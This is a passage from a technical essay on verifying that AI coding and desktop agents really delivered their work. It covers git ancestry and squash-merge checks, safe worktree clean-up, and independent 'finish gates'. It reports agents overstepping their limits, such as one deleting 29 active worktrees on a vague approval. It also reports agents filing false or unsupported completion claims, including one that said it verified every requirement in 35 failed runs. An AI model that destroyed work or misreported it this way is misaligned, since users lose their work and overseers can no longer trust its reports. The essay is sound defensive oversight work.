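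| Test | Check out with an empty discount field | Compare the date, time zone, attendees and alert with the request |
| Other places | Branches, worktrees, stashes, loose and ignored files, open pull requests | .ics files, other calendars, unsaved forms, other dates |
| If misplaced | Merge the fix and repeat the check | Import the file or create the event, then repeat the check |

For the checkout fix, the operator can run `git merge-base --is-ancestor` in the fresh clone, with the recorded hash and main as arguments. According to Git's manual, the command exits with zero if the commit is in main's history and one if it isn't, in which case the agent probably pushed it to another branch. Any other code indicates an error, and the most likely cause in a fresh clone is that nobody pushed the commit. The operator then runs the checkout test, because a commit in main's history can still contain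 a bug. If the aim is to stop the crash for customers, the fix has to be in the live shop, so the operator also has to find out which commit the server is running.

An .ics file on its own has no event number from the calendar service, so a missing number is an early warning that the event may not be in the calendar. If the event isn't in the operator's calendar, somebody should search the other calendars before creating it, to avoid booking the meeting twice.

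A fix reported as "misplaced" only has to be moved, while one reported as "absent" needs another attempt. Searching for the recorded identifier first reduces the risk of accepting an abandoned draft. "Absent" means only that the artifact wasn't in the places searched, so the result should list those places.

### When to delete a worktree

Clean-up needs its own rule because a mistake can destroy the only copy of the work. An agent at Mergify deleted 29 active worktrees after a vague approval. Bernstein, a program that manages coding agents, has a clean-up command that tries to prevent such losses. It first looks for worktrees whose agent no longer seems to be running. A missing process record doesn't make a worktree safe to delete, because finished work is likely to be stranded there after a crash.

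The command then runs two checks inside each candidate:

1. `git status --porcelain` lists uncommitted changes, including new files, in a form that programs can read. If it lists anything, Bernstein keeps the worktree.
2. `git merge-base --is-ancestor HEAD main` tests whether main's history contains the worktree's latest commit. If it doesn't, Bernstein normally keeps the worktree.

If the Git checks are inconclusive, for example because a command times out, Bernstein also keeps the worktree. Before each deletion, it records the commit hash and whether the worktree held unsaved work. If it can't write that record, it doesn't delete anything. An operator can override the checks with `--force-unsaved`, which requires a second confirmation unless the operator also passes `--yes`.

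These checks are better at preventing the loss of work than at confirming that it was delivered. GZA's empty branch would have passed both, since the folder was clean and main presumably already had the branch's latest commit. Deleting that worktree would have been harmless, but marking the task as done would have been wrong. The first check also misses ignored files, so deleting a worktree that passes can still destroy them.

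The second check can make the opposite error after a squash merge. Suppose main is at commit A and the agent's branch adds commits B and C. A squash merge combines their changes in a new commit, S, so main's history is A, S. The fix is on main, but C is not in main's history, so the ancestry check reports C as unmerged. Copying commits with `git cherry-pick` has a similar effect because the copies usually get new hashes. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), an assistant that gives each task its own branch and worktree, merges its agents' work this way.

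This error is fairly safe for clean-up, because Bernstein keeps a folder that it could have deleted. But old folders will accumulate, and an operator tired of them may force a deletion that includes unmerged work. A delivery check that used only the ancestry test would wrongly report a merged fix as misplaced.

gitsweeper's *squash merge detection*, part of the manual for a tool that finds old branches, reports that about 24% of deletable branches were detectable only by looking for squash merges. The figure may come from a single repository. gitsweeper's notes describe one with 80 local branches, of which 49 were safe to delete. The ancestry test found 37 of them, and the other 12 (24%) required GitHub's record of merged pull requests. The share will be higher in projects that squash every merge.

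Several methods compare the changes instead of the hashes:

- **Comparing patches.** Git can compute a code from the text of a change, which stays the same when the commit hash changes. Gautier (2024), in *Detecting squash-merged branches (and question about git-diff-tree)*, found that the built-in command `git cherry` detected squashed branches only if they had a single commit. A script can get around this by comparing the branch's combined change with each commit on main. According to gitsweeper's *detection strategy*, the comparison can still fail if somebody resolved a conflict differently during the merge.
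- **Trial merge.** Microsoft's *How can I check that all the changes in a git branch* (2024) suggests merging the branch into a temporary copy of main. If the merge changes nothing, main already has the work.
- **The pull request's record.** The hosting site knows which pull requests have merged. The operator can save the hash of the squash commit as the artifact's new identifier.

The pull request's record is the simplest of these, but it can mislead if the agent adds a commit after the merge, as in the "already on that PR" case. The operator should compare the branch's latest commit with the last one in the pull request. The script in Graphite's *The Branch Dumping Ground* does not recognise a branch as merged if it gained a commit after the merge. Graphite treats this as an imperfection, but it is the right result for clean-up because the new commit may exist only on that branch.

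### Which steps have evidence behind them

Most of the procedure is engineering advice. The best test of any part of it is in *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), where a desktop agent must pass a "finish gate" before it can stop. The gate is a separate model call that receives the task and the computer's saved state but not the agent's messages or plan. It must find the file or application record that the task names, and it may not accept evidence from a side file that the agent created. If it rejects the work, the agent can try again, for up to three rounds.

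One task involved importing 14 events into a calendar. The file in the Downloads folder contained all of them, but the gate read the calendar's own records and found only eight. Checking only the file would have missed the problem.

The agent fully completed 26.9% of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks with the gate and 23.1% without it, or about 29 tasks instead of 25. Its average partial score was 61.6% with the gate and 57.5% without it. A difference of four tasks could be due to chance, so the gate's benefit is plausible but not established. The agent retried 28 tasks after a rejection and fully completed six of them.

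*StructAgent* (2026) has a similar gate, which treats an agent's claim to be done as a proposal. In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences. The gate rejected the claim when only eight were present and accepted it when all 21 were. This is a single example chosen by the developers.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep the required location in its own field | Indirect: Sun and colleagues found that fixed fields protected other restrictions better than repeated summaries did |
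| Record an identifier | Advice, supported by cases in which the agent tested or reported on the wrong version |
| Read the saved state without the agent's account | Tested in *StateAct*, with a small and uncertain gain |
| Read it from the recipient's position | Advice; METR used a version of it but did not measure its effect |
| Run the acceptance test there | Advice, supported by individual cases |
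| Check inherited notes against the files | Advice; KC and Budathoki gave this instruction to every agent |
| Report "misplaced" and "absent" separately | Advice |
| Delay clean-up until delivery | Advice, supported by cases of lost work |

Yang, He and colleagues propose similar questions for people who review agents' reports, such as whether the evidence belongs to the named version, and they also say the effect of their proposals is untested. The advice is still reasonable without a test where the mechanism is clear. For example, deleting the only copy of a file loses it. It is less clear how often the full procedure would catch a problem that a quicker check would miss.

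### Errors that remain

An agent can write a false receipt without meaning to deceive anyone, for example if it tested its own copy and assumed that the recipient had the same one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs on Terminal-Bench 4 by an agent using the model Kimi K3. The agent ended 35 of them with a final report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. It couldn't see the official tests, so it had to rely on its own checks. The program that runs the delivery check should therefore write the receipt and store it where the agent can't edit it.

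Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. An operator with little time could accept an agent's statement that it hasn't finished and spend that time checking claims of success.

Software can help choose which claims to check. Yang, He and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37.2%), though many of these were unrelated to delivery. Their detector, which compares a report with the transcript, caught 87.0% of such claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra, given a one-line request, caught 59.7%. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector. Neither method inspects the required location, so neither can show whether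 the work is still there.

An independent check can also miss the same errors as the agent or the grader. *StateAct*'s gate was right in eight of its nine final rejections, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Only 14 were structural errors, such as a wrong path, that it could reasonably have caught. Most had the right form but the wrong content, and the gate tended to misread the source in the same way as the agent, so a pass from such a gate is weak evidence that the content is right.

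A check can also miss work simply because it looks in the wrong place. Brown and colleagues reproduce a judge's prompt that recommends `git diff HEAD` and `git status` and states that a clean tree means no change was made. That is wrong if the agent has committed its fix. A harness that collects only uncommitted changes would make the same mistake, so the two results would agree and seem to confirm each other. The "no commits produced" case shows that a second check helps little when it uses the wrong reference. It's better to combine checks that can fail in different ways, such as searching for the commit and visiting the live checkout page.

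The artifact can also change after the check. If a colleague reverts the fix, Git undoes it with a new commit but keeps the original in the history, so the ancestry test still succeeds even though the shop crashes again. An attendee can move a meeting after the agent has confirmed it. A receipt describes the work only as it was when the receipt was written, so anyone who relies on it later should repeat the acceptance test, especially before deleting other copies.

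How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let c be the cost of a check, p the chance that the work hasn't arrived although the agent says it has, d the chance that the check notices, and L the cost of discovering the problem later. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself if

c < p × d × L.

In the cases that Yang, He and colleagues traced, dealing with a false report took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. If a check takes one minute and catches 90% of problems, it saves time when the probability of a problem, p, is above 1 / (0.9 × 12.7), or about 8.7%. If the harm to the operator from a broken checkout is equivalent to losing two hours, the threshold falls to about 0.9%. The first threshold is probably too high, because the 12.7 minutes exclude the time users spent reading and testing the work and any harm to customers.

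Looking up a commit on main or an event in a calendar takes seconds, so a harness can do it after every run. Running the full test suite on a fresh clone may take much longer, so an operator could reserve it for work that other people or agents will build on, or for just before clean-up deletes the only other copy.
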